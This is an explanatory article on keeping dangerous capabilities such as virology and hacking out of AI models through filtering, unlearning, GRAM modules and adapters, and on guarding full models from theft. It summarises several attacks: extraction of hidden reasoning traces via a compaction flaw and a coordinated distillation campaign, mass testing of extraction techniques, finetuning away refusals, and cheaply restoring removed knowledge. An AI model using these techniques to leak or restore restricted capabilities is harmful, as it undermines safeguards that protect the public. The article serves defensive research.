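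Vetted users also share answers lawfully, by quoting them in emails, grant applications and published papers. They may paste them into another company's chatbot, which is risky because DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot have all used their customers' conversations as material for distillation. A developer can require users to store answers on isolated machines, delete them after a few months and report any theft. But it can't reasonably stop scientists from publishing, and scientists need to keep some records so that others can check their work.

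### Defences and what they cost users

Keeping logs gives a developer its best chance of noticing someone slowly collecting a model's answers through several accounts. Without logs, it can miss a lot, as Anthropic's September report shows. A platform serving dozens of life-science researchers, some with military links, reached Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform used a service with zero data retention, which hid what the researchers were asking. Offering a full model through a cloud company may also leave a developer unable to look for distillation. CNAS notes that Amazon, for example, promises its customers not to share their requests and answers with the companies whose models they use.

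The logs are also worth stealing. If 10,000 users each received 20 answers a day, 30 days of logs would hold six million answers, twenty times as many as the laboratory's archive, and take up about 30 gigabytes. Anthropic plans to let some customers store this material themselves, which would replace one large target with many small ones, some of them badly guarded.

To detect distillation, developers combine classifiers that read the requests with checks on who sends them and how often. The joint advisory recommends rate limits and closer attention to new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. Toner warns that such measures will probably also flag legitimate customers. A laboratory comparing 5,000 variants of a protein, for example, would send the same kind of long, repetitive series of questions that someone copying the model might. But a developer with a few thousand vetted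 customers can call the laboratory and ask what the questions are for.

The advisory also suggests giving suspected copiers worse answers without telling them. SecureWorld points out that honest heavy users may now wonder whether this is happening to them. Doing this in a privileged tier would be a bad idea, because a vaccine researcher might act on a deliberately shallow answer. Openly suspending the suspected account would be safer.

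O'Shei objects to hiding reasoning traces, arguing that users pay for the reasoning and need to see it because it often shows the first sign that an AI agent has gone off course.

The traces are also difficult to keep hidden. In October, the security firm Xint revealed that it had used a feature for compressing long conversations to recover reasoning that OpenAI meant to hide. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, reports that OpenAI had already strengthened its protections in August, after other researchers found a related weakness at three leading developers. Those changes didn't cover the compression feature. Xint discovered the gap that same month, and OpenAI fixed it on October 23. The finding shows that training material leaked, but it doesn't show that a capability was copied, because Xint did not report training a model on what it recovered.

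Other people looked for such leaks with worse intentions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, active since early July, that extracted hidden reasoning by manipulating exchanges with the models. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or access stored user conversations.

In OpenAI's internal test of attempts to extract reasoning from earlier messages, the success rate has since fallen from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. But attackers can beat the average rate by testing many techniques first. Anthropic watched one company try more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then use the few that worked in a larger campaign.

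That many odd requests would attract attention in a privileged tier, but an attacker could test on the public model first, using accounts they don't mind losing. If the full model runs on the same software, a technique that works on the public model may need only a few tries from a stolen privileged account. Redaction doesn't prevent this, because the weakness Xint found was in a feature of the service around the model. A developer could reduce the risk by switching off such features for the full model, but this would make long projects more awkward for vetted users.

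## Storing the restricted capability as a separate part

A developer that serves a privileged tier of users needs a full-capability model at some point. Redaction methods differ in whether the developer must build that model before the redacted one, and in whether the developer can later separate out the dangerous part and store it elsewhere.

### Which methods start from a full model

Unlearning always starts from a full model, because there has to be a capability to remove, whereas with data filtering a full model exists only if somebody decides to train one. However, filtering requires a way to recognise the texts to be filtered. Rathi and Radford labelled theirs with help from models far more capable than the ones they were training, and they note that models so far ahead become harder to find as the trained models grow. A leading developer would probably label texts with its previous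 model, which may well be a full one.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, combined unlearning with distillation. They first showed why unlearning alone is fragile. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean standing in for the restricted capability, and a second model on English only. Then they finetuned the bilingual model until its outputs nearly matched those of the English-only model. With a little training on Korean text, it still regained Korean much faster than the English-only model could learn it. But when they trained a new, randomly initialized network to imitate the same outputs, that network learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, because the leftover Korean was in the old weights and imitation did not transfer it.

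A developer can use this by unlearning a capability in the usual way and then distilling the result into a new network. Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging a copy of the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

*θ*<sub>damaged</sub> = (1 − *α*)*θ*<sub>unlearned</sub> + *αβN*

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *N* for random noise and *β* for the strength of the noise. The developer sets *α* between 0 and 1. A higher *α* destroys more of the leftover capability but makes the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted finetuning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. Producing it took 60–80% as much computing power as training from scratch and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

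The results were weaker when the researchers tried to remove weapons-related knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters (weights). The repaired model scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test, and rival methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did not distill for long enough.

For arrangement B, a developer could give the original model to the privileged tier and the distilled one to the public, using the compute of 1.6 to 1.8 training runs instead of two. The method is a poor choice for arrangement D because the developer would have to delete both the original and the unlearned model, whereas filtering takes one run and never creates a full model. The method makes most sense for developers who already distil their large models into cheaper ones, since unlearning first adds little compute.

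Two other methods keep the restricted capability in a separate part. With GRAM, the developer trains removable modules together with the rest of the model. With the other method, the developer trains a small add-on, called an adapter, on top of a finished model.

| Method | Does making the redacted model require a full one? | What still holds the capability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Yes | The original model, and often the unlearned one |
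| Distillation from an unlearned model | Yes | The original and the unlearned model |
| GRAM | Yes, throughout training | The modules, and any saved intermediate versions |
| Data filtering | No | Only the withheld texts |
| Data filtering, then an adapter | No | The adapter and the withheld texts |

### How GRAM works

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) is the most thoroughly tested version so far of arrangement C, the model with a removable module. Researchers at the technology company AE Studio developed it with Anthropic and published it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026).

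Each layer of a standard language model contains a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM keeps this block as part of the core and places a few much smaller blocks beside it, one for each restricted subject. A subject's small blocks, taken across all the layers, make up its module. For an input *h*, the output of the blocks in one layer is:

output = core(*h*) + *m*<sub>1</sub> × module<sub>1</sub>(*h*) + *m*<sub>2</sub> × module<sub>2</sub>(*h*) + …

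Each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Training then goes as follows:

1. The developer labels the training texts as general or as belonging to one of the restricted subjects, and feeds them to the model in batches.
2. On a general batch, the core learns. Some of the time, a randomly chosen module is also on and learns too, so that the core gets used to working with and without modules.
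3. On a virology batch, the core and the virology module predict the text together, while the other modules stay off. The virology module always learns from the batch. The core learns from it only some of the time.
4. After training, the developer switches off or deletes the modules that a group of users shouldn't have.

In the main experiments, the core learned from about half of the restricted batches so that it would not miss useful general knowledge in texts such as virology papers. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simpler account, in which only the module learns from restricted text.

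In Wybitul's proposal, the model itself would activate the virology module, whereas in GRAM the developer decides which modules are on. A user can't switch on a GRAM module by rewording a request, so a jailbreak of the public version would reach only what the core has learned.

### Measuring what the model has lost

Roland and colleagues measure success with a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data, and record how its error in predicting text on each subject falls during training. They then take another model's final error on a subject and look up when the baseline had the same error:

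compute ratio = (baseline training needed to reach the other model's error) ÷ (baseline training needed to reach the baseline's own final error)

A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as the baseline on that subject, and 0.5 means it is as good as the baseline was halfway through training. Removal would ideally bring the ratio to 0, but even perfect filtering doesn't, because much of a virology paper is ordinary English that any decent model can predict. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean the model has kept 60% of its virology knowledge.

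The first test used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own module. In one story, a man hears a strange whirring outside his house. The model continued the story with a small, glowing alien when the module for alien encounters was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

The compute ratio for removed topics averaged 0.77, compared with 0.78 for models trained on filtered data. After a finetuning attack, the ratios were 0.86 and 0.87. For MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the forbidden subject, the ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98, so the method lost nearly all its effect.

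On the stories, when the core never learned from restricted text, the ratio was 0.69 for removed topics and 0.90 for general topics. When it always did, the ratios rose to 0.89 and 0.97. A developer using GRAM has to choose a point between these extremes, and a more useful public model will have more of the restricted capability left in its core.

### Virology, hacking, nuclear physics and Lisp

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters. The general data was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The four restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general data included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the restricted ones,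 so that a model without virology would not do badly just because it had never seen a scientific paper.

They compared five versions of the model, one with no restricted subjects and four with one restricted subject each. Filtering needed a separate training run for each version. GRAM produced all five from a single run, using a fifth of the training compute, and its results were close to those of filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on the subjects it removed. It also resisted finetuning about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt again lost most of its effect.

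Removing a module had a quite precise effect. In a sentence about how the herpes virus HSV-1 lies dormant, the model without the virology module became worse at predicting words such as "latency" and "viral" but predicted the ordinary words between them almost as well as before.

GRAM saves four fifths of the training runs only if a developer wants five versions of the model. A developer who wants one public model and one full model would need two runs with filtering and one with GRAM, a saving of half. The saving would be far larger if each group of vetted users received only its own subject. The four modules can be on or off in 16 combinations. The model did as well on virology with all four on as with only the virology module on, although it had never trained with all four on. In the tests on children's stories, the modules also stayed separate when there were up to 20 of them.

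In these experiments, every text had a correct label, which is unrealistic for a large training set. Roland and colleagues therefore removed half the labels in a test with 400-million-parameter models. For filtering, they treated unlabelled text as general, so the filtered model learned from a good deal of virology. With GRAM, the core and all the modules learned from the unlabelled text together. With the modules removed, GRAM's compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower means better removal). GRAM's general performance was slightly worse, at 0.96 against 0.99.

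The likely reason is that a module already specialised in virology from labelled papers also learns most of the virology in the unlabelled ones. Roland and colleagues haven't confirmed this. They also tested the model only with every module removed, so it is unclear how useful the modules would have been to vetted users. A real developer would run a classifier over the unlabelled half, which should narrow the gap, but no classifier catches everything, so a method that tolerates missed texts is still valuable.

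### Larger models and a small attacker

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results were close to filtering's at every size. As model size increased, GRAM fell further behind the baseline on removed subjects, and a finetuning attack restored less of the removed capability. The results for the two largest sizes each come from a single run.

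The second trend results partly from how the researchers set up the attack. The simulated attacker always had about 0.5 million tokens of text on each removed subject. That was around a fifth of the text on the subject that the baseline was trained on for the smallest model, but only about 0.2% for the largest. A real attacker who steals a bigger model could also collect more text. Roland and colleagues describe their attacker as limited and expect that much more data or computing power would partly restore the capability even in a filtered model.

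Some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Virology overlaps with ordinary medicine, and finding security flaws overlaps with understanding code, so this could be a serious problem for the subjects that developers worry about most. Nobody has shown that GRAM works at the size of a leading commercial model. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would get stronger or weaker when a developer then trains the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They measured how well models predict text, which is a good but imperfect guide to what people can do with them. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its commercial models and isn't sure that it ever will.

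A reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can work out missing knowledge for themselves. Roland and colleagues replied that the developer of a closed model could still monitor what users feed into it. That is a reasonable answer for a hosted model, but it doesn't help with a stolen core, because the new owner could give it a library of virology papers without the developer seeing.

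### Adding the capability afterwards

A developer can also train a redacted model first and add the capability later. Of the common ways to do this, LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes the least compute. It leaves the existing weights unchanged and trains two thin tables of numbers for each chosen part of the network. When the model runs, it adds the product of each pair of tables to the corresponding weights. Together the tables form the adapter, and removing it restores the redacted model.

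Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only, then trained a LoRA adapter the same size as a GRAM module for each restricted subject. At 800 million parameters, this worked about as well as GRAM for the same amount of training compute. However, performance fell in every category when all four adapters were active, which would be a problem for a tier whose users need both virology and programming. With half the labels missing, adapters did no better than filtering, because the base model had learned from the unlabelled texts. The researchers add that LoRA suits small amounts of restricted text and may struggle when there is much more to learn.

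Adapters have a security advantage that these scores don't measure. With GRAM, the full model is on the large training cluster for the whole run. With an adapter, that cluster holds only a redacted model, and the developer can add the capability in a much shorter run at a small secure site. For a developer that worries mainly about theft and has good labels, this advantage could easily outweigh GRAM's better scores.

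Rathi and Radford suggest something similar without adapters. A developer would release a filtered model to the public and continue training a copy on the withheld texts for trusted users. They argue that this would be fairly cheap for the developer but still quite expensive for an adversary. Their evidence is that filtering is most effective early in training, since starting it 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective. This supports the claim only indirectly, because those models were trained on the forbidden texts at the start of training, not at the end.

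The claim also needs an explanation of why the same training should be cheap for the developer but expensive for an attacker. The developer already has the withheld texts, the machines and the staff, but a well-equipped attacker may have all three too. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) restored what filtering had removed from a three-billion-parameter protein model for at most about $80 of computing time. They estimate that doing the same to a filtered language model with 6.9 billion parameters would cost less than $100, if the attacker already had suitable texts. Leading models are far larger and would cost more to restore, but a method that makes restoration cheap for the developer probably makes it cheaper for a thief too.

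Restoring a capability on demand shortens the time a full model exists. If a developer restored virology only for a three-month vaccine project, then during the other nine months of the year a thief would find only the redacted model and the texts.

### Where to keep the module

Roland and colleagues studied whether removal works, but not how to guard the removed part. Any assessment of the security of separate storage therefore relies on reasoning from the design, because there are no measurements.

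The most convenient way to use GRAM is to serve everyone from the same servers, turning modules on for vetted users and off for the rest, but this is also the least secure setup. A module that is off is still in the server's files. Roland and colleagues found that a capability returned to its full level as they gradually raised its module's setting from 0 to 1. A thief who copied the files could do the same, so one theft would take both the core and the modules, as in arrangement A. A permissions mistake would also be dangerous, because a misused marker like the one that switched off Anthropic's biology classifiers could leave a virology module on.

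| Where the module is | What a thief gets from a public site | What a thief gets from the privileged tier's site | Effect of a mistake in users' permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every server, switched off for the public | The full model | The full model | Could open the capability to anyone |
| Only on the privileged tier's servers | The core | The full model | None on public servers |
| Offline and encrypted between projects | The core | The core, unless a project is running | None between projects |
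| Deleted everywhere | The core | The core | None |

Keeping the modules off the public servers gives arrangement C the same small footprint as arrangement B. It doesn't make the privileged tier's site safer, because the servers there need both the core and the module. However, the developer could split the tier by subject, so that neither a break-in at the virologists' site nor a stolen virology account would give a criminal access to the hacking module.

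### A small target

A module is much smaller than the model it completes. In the model with 5 billion parameters, each module had 351 million, or about 700 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. An insider searching a full model's files would find billions of numbers with no indication of which ones concern viruses, but GRAM puts those numbers in one labeled module.

A limit on outgoing data is one of the better defences against theft, but it protects a small module less well than a full model. In the earlier example, copying a two-terabyte full model out of a small privileged site with such a limit would take 400 days. A module 7% as large as its core, as in the 5-billion-parameter model, would be 140 gigabytes and take 28 days. The thief would still need the core, but could copy it from a busy public site in less than a day. On this measure, arrangement C is worse than arrangement B, in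 which the thief has to copy the full model out of the guarded site. The same weakness applies to an adapter, and to any full model that differs only slightly from the public one.

If the developer publishes the core and keeps the modules for vetted users, a thief needs to steal only the modules, and a single leak of them would give the full model to everyone who had downloaded the core. Removing the modules before release would still be much better than releasing them. AE Studio is keen on using the method for public releases. According to its *GRAM momentum edition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the research as one of the promising methods for making open-weight models safer.

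In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) keep only a small secret key separate. The published weights contain the restricted capability in scrambled form. The key lists which parts of the network to swap with one another, and the capability appears only after the user makes the swaps. They calculate that the key for a model with 100 billion parameters would take up about 266 kilobytes, compared with 1.9 gigabytes for an adapter. They consider this better than withholding adapters, which become harder to distribute securely as models grow and leave part of the model unpublished.

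El Feghali and colleagues tested their method by hiding 400 invented biographies in a small model. Finetuning on half of them did not reveal the other half, and recall stayed near zero until an attacker had more than 90% of the key. They offer no mathematical proof of security, and they found that the weights partly reveal which parts of the network the key rearranges, though not how. Even if the lock were perfect, the key could leak as LLaMA's weights did, because everyone in the privileged tier would hold it. It is also a much smaller file, small enough to email. After a leak, nobody could change the lock on weights that the public had already downloaded.

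### Locking it away or deleting it

Separate storage helps most when vetted users need the capability only occasionally. The developer can encrypt the module, put it on a drive with no network connection and keep the key in another building. A thief then needs the core, the drive and the key. The developer could also give the key to a public health agency, so that neither could restore the full model alone. The core stays in use while the module is locked away. A full model could be locked away in the same way, but the developer would then need to train a separate redacted model for everyday work.

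Encryption protects the module only while nobody is using it. To answer a virologist's question, a server has to decrypt the module, and an attacker who controls that server may be able to copy it from memory. Confidential computing would make this harder. For a tier with thousands of daily users, the module would be decrypted on at least one server at all times, so encrypting the other copies would achieve little.

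Deleting the module makes arrangement C close to arrangement D, except that the core has already learned from some of the restricted texts. Every intermediate version saved during a GRAM run also contains the modules, so a developer that deletes only the final module could still have dozens of nearly finished full models in its backups.

The withheld texts also need guarding. A developer that hopes to restore virology one day will want to keep them, sorted by subject. For the 5-billion-parameter model, the virology texts would come to roughly 250 million tokens, or about a gigabyte. Most of them may be available in public libraries, but a thief who took the collection along with the redacted model would not have to find and sort them, and so would avoid much of the work that was supposed to make restoration difficult.

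## How secure a model is if it never learned the capability

Even arrangement D, which has no full model, carries some risk, because a thief can steal the redacted model and teach it the missing capability. The security the developer gains therefore depends on how much data, computing power and skill the thief needs to do this.

A thief could also start from a model that anyone can download. Stealing a redacted model makes sense only if it is clearly better than these free models, which lag behind the leading commercial models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

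### Teaching biology to a filtered model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on the full collection of text. For the others, they filtered out documents on topics close to biological weapons but harmless in themselves.

A simple program first searched every document for specialist terms, which another AI model had extracted from 24,453 scientific papers. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training data. The stricter version of the filter removed all the flagged documents. In the milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored some of them. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

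The researchers then gave the models WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on knowledge related to biological weapons. A test-taker can score 46% just by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version that scores each answer separately, so that a model can't compare them. On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge was about as good as the unfiltered model's.

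O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by finetuning them on the same 24,453 papers. They went through the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of text). The models learned some of the missing biology but still scored below the unfiltered model. Defences that developers add after training had withstood less than a tenth as much finetuning.

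The UK AI Security Institute, whose staff took part in the study, considers filtering one of the two most important techniques for making downloadable models safer. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* gives the same tenfold advantage, as does the Singapore Consensus, but all three publications rely on one experiment.

### What the second step costs

Ten thousand steps is not many. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps already has the computers, code and expertise to run thousands more at little extra cost. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. From this, Maiwald and colleagues worked out that one full run takes about ten chip-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour, and so estimated the cost at less than $100. That run didn't quite bring the filtered model up to the unfiltered one's level, so a complete restoration might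 cost somewhat more.

The data could cost much more than the computing. Producing the WMDP exams and collections of papers cost over $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues think that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and consult experts to assemble good material, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to get than their harmless substitute. But they haven't measured how the effort put into a dataset affects an attack's success. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers still call it unclear how much of an obstacle the data is.

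EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the experiment by the research group that led it, claims only that filtering provides resistance. The group doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data, but hopes it will be enough against "data-scarce actors". That description doesn't fit a foreign intelligence service with its own virologists, or a thief who took the developer's sorted collection of withheld texts along with the model.

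Training data for some capabilities is free. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences. They trained models of five sizes on data with all viral proteins removed. In the strictest version, they also removed close relatives of those proteins from other organisms. Filtering made the largest model noticeably worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

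The researchers then finetuned the filtered models on the missing sequences, most of which anyone can download. The table shows how much computation the strictly filtered models needed to predict viral sequences as well as unfiltered models of the same size. One exaFLOP is 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations.

| Parameters | Computing power to restore the capability |
|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs |
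| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, or $47 to $79 |

Training the largest model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Restoring what the filter had removed took at most about 0.4% of that.

The cost of restoring a subject rises with model size. It grew about twelvefold from 150 million to 650 million parameters, and a little over fourfold from there to 3 billion. If it kept growing at a rate between these two, restoring one subject in a model with a trillion parameters would cost between about $20,000 and $1.5 million. This is a very rough guess, since it extrapolates from protein models to language models, and to a model more than 300 times as large. But even the higher figure is less than 1% of what Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra, and a state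 could easily afford it.

But a well-funded attacker can still fail. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff tried to make the gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could before the company published its weights. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. Then they trained it on biology tasks, with access to a web browser. The tasks drew on public exam questions, datasets that OpenAI had built with specialists, and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted mistakes.

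Finetuning improved gpt-oss a lot, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols, and it beat OpenAI's o3 model on only one of four biology tests, by one point. Wallace and colleagues add that a novice probably couldn't have assembled some of the datasets. The experiment is good evidence that finetuning can't easily raise a model far above its general level of ability. It is less reassuring about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable in general than gpt-oss.

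### Filtering single words

Rathi and Radford filtered tokens in two ways to remove medical knowledge from their models while keeping knowledge of biology. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced those tokens, so the model never saw them.

The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. It would need about one 7,000th of the computing used for the largest model with placeholders, or about one 30th when the researchers filtered whole documents. The largest token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. These models did about as well as the unfiltered model on questions outside biology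 and medicine, and slightly worse on biology.

The 7,000-fold slowdown is much larger than the compute ratios in the GRAM experiments. One likely reason is that Rathi and Radford tried to score only the medical words in their test texts, not the ordinary English around them.

A thief doesn't have to do 7,000 times as much work, because a stolen model already knows English, chemistry and a good deal of biology. Rathi and Radford measured the work needed by finetuning their models, and one unlearned with RMU, on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model. The model that had read the medical tokens without learning to predict them needed three times as many, and the model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many.

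The last figure is surprisingly small compared with the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments used different subjects, filters and unlearning methods, and measured recovery differently, so neither figure is a general rule. A developer that filters whole documents can't assume the capability will be ten times harder to restore than in an unlearned model. However, the gap widened as models grew, because RMU lost its resistance faster than filtering did.

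### Why unlearned models recover so quickly

Before the attack, the RMU model was much worse at medical text than any of the filtered models, but its error fell steeply almost as soon as the finetuning started. As Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean showed, unlearning usually leaves most of the old knowledge in the weights and adds something that prevents the model from using it. An attacker only has to undo this addition, rather than teach the model the subject as they would have to if it had never seen it.

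O'Brien and colleagues found an even clearer sign of this with circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its own processing of a forbidden subject. When they finetuned the protected models on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology, the protection quickly failed and the models regained their knowledge of the subject. Filtered models finetuned on the same articles did not gain that knowledge.

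Developers of unlearning methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues write that when other researchers attack the same kinds of models, the best withstand several hundred training steps. The UK AI Security Institute thinks that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to defeat current methods.

A thief who takes a redacted model made by unlearning may need to do almost nothing to restore the dangerous knowledge. They may not need any virology papers, which would otherwise be the expensive part. A developer should therefore guard such a model as carefully as a full one, and shouldn't put copies on dozens of public sites on the grounds that the dangerous knowledge is gone. Distilling the unlearned model into a new network, as Lee and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem.

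Because an unlearned model can pass outside tests, a developer has to attack its own model to find out how quickly the capability returns.

### Suppressing a subject during training

A developer can also combine filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) trained models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters, again with medicine as the stand-in. They removed the most medical 20% of the text, then used the most medical quarter of the removed text to train the model away from such text.

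In simplified form, ordinary training adjusts the weights *θ* to reduce the error *L* in predicting text:

*θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*(permitted text)

After every 50 such steps, Glarou and Jaggi added one that increased the error on medical text:

*θ* ← *θ* + *cη*∇*L*(medical text)

Here ∇*L* is the direction in which the error grows fastest, *η* is the step size, and *c* strengthens the suppression. They set *c* to 5 for most models and to 3 for the largest. Then they finetuned each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens of this training it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

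| Method | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million tokens | 0.12 million | 0.12 million | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 0.18 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 million | 0.47 million | 1.58 million | 2.09 million |

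Suppression tripled the smallest model's resistance and increased the largest model's about twentyfold. RMU seems to do better here than in Rathi and Radford's experiment, but only because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model they had already filtered. It still added little. Before the attack, the largest RMU model did worse on medical questions than the suppressed model, yet it needed only a fourteenth as many tokens to recover.

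All of these numbers are small in absolute terms. The papers in *Deep Ignorance* averaged roughly 6,200 tokens each. At that length, the largest filtered model caught up after about 16 papers and the suppressed one after about 340. One person could collect that many papers in a day.

Sixteen papers were enough here, while 24,453 weren't enough for O'Brien and colleagues, probably mainly because the two teams measured different things. A model can quickly learn the style and common vocabulary of medical papers, which reduces its prediction error, but it needs much more text to answer exam questions. Glarou and Jaggi saw part of this pattern. They continued the attack on the largest suppressed model for about eight times as long as it took to catch up on medical papers, and it still did worse on medical questions than the model they had only filtered. By then, however, it was no better protected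 on those questions than the token-filtered model.

Suppression damaged the models' knowledge of biology more than document filtering did, though it barely affected subjects further from medicine. It also requires the developer to use restricted texts throughout the main training run, so the developer can't keep them off the large cluster, which filtering alone would allow.

### Small models and stand-in subjects

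None of these filtering experiments used a language model with more than 6.9 billion parameters. The results may carry over to larger ones, because filtering reduced performance on the forbidden subject more as models grew in Rathi and Radford's experiments, in the protein study and in the tests of GRAM. Scaling up the protein models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved predictions about mutations in viral proteins by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with laboratory measurements.

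The evidence on whether larger models are also harder to restore is mixed. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger filtered models needed less finetuning data to catch up, relative to their original training data, than smaller ones did. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein study, larger models needed more. The disagreement may come partly from how much data the models were originally trained on. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, so the same number of finetuning tokens would be a smaller share of a larger model's training data.

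Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few that a user supplies. Tests on models with 2 billion parameters can't rule this out.

Testing on stand-in subjects is a separate weakness, because a medical exam or harmless biology questions mostly measure facts, while a person trying to produce a virus would need a model that can plan work and explain why an experiment failed. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were not trained to follow instructions, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them once the unfiltered version answered half of the standard WMDP-Bio questions correctly. The experiments are therefore convincing evidence about whether filtering keeps knowledge out of a model, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous the restored model would be. O'Brien and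 colleagues also caution that better attacks than theirs probably exist.

### Texts the filter misses

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the best available example of incomplete filtering in a model that people use. OpenAI screened the model's training data for dangerous biology with filters built for an earlier model, and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. They expected gpt-oss to do worse at biology, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict.

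Half of a large collection of biology papers is still a large collection, and many papers repeat information found in others. The result is therefore stronger evidence against partial filtering than against thorough filtering. Casper and colleagues note that such comparisons are difficult because developers rarely publish how much data they removed.

Rathi and Radford tested how labeling errors affect filtering. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they deliberately added more errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective, though further errors had less and less effect. They could compensate by removing everything that looked even slightly medical. This also removed a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model could learn most of what it needed from the rest.

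EleutherAI similarly found that most general test scores barely changed after its search for specialist terms removed nearly a tenth of the documents, many of them harmless. The group concluded that developers should worry more about removing too little than too much. That is sensible advice for virology, which makes up a small part of human writing. It would be harder to follow for computer security, because a filter that removed everything slightly suspicious would also remove a lot of ordinary programming.

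The web also contains text in hundreds of languages. A list of English terms will miss a Chinese or Russian paper on the same virus unless the developer translates the list. A model trained on all three languages can use what it learned in one to answer in another.

### Facts from outside the model

A model can use a fact it never learned if somebody puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 biology questions, each based on the summary of one scientific paper. The filtered models did little better than chance when they saw only the question, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they also saw the summary. Models with circuit breaking resisted even when given the summary, but a thief could remove that protection by finetuning. None of the defences withstood finetuning and the summaries together.

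This is a serious limitation for models that search the web, and a thief with a library of virology papers could skip the finetuning. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model probably offers limited help in such cases, because a person could use the same search tool directly.

That reply underestimates how much a model that reads well can help someone who doesn't understand the papers. But the test gave the models exactly the right summary, which made the task easier. In real work, somebody has to know what to look for, recognise a bad source and combine results from many papers. Human experts are better at this than laypeople, so a model trained without virology may be a poor researcher even with a library. Casper and colleagues consider this plausible but know of no direct test in large models. The library would also lack much practical know-how, because virologists never write it down.

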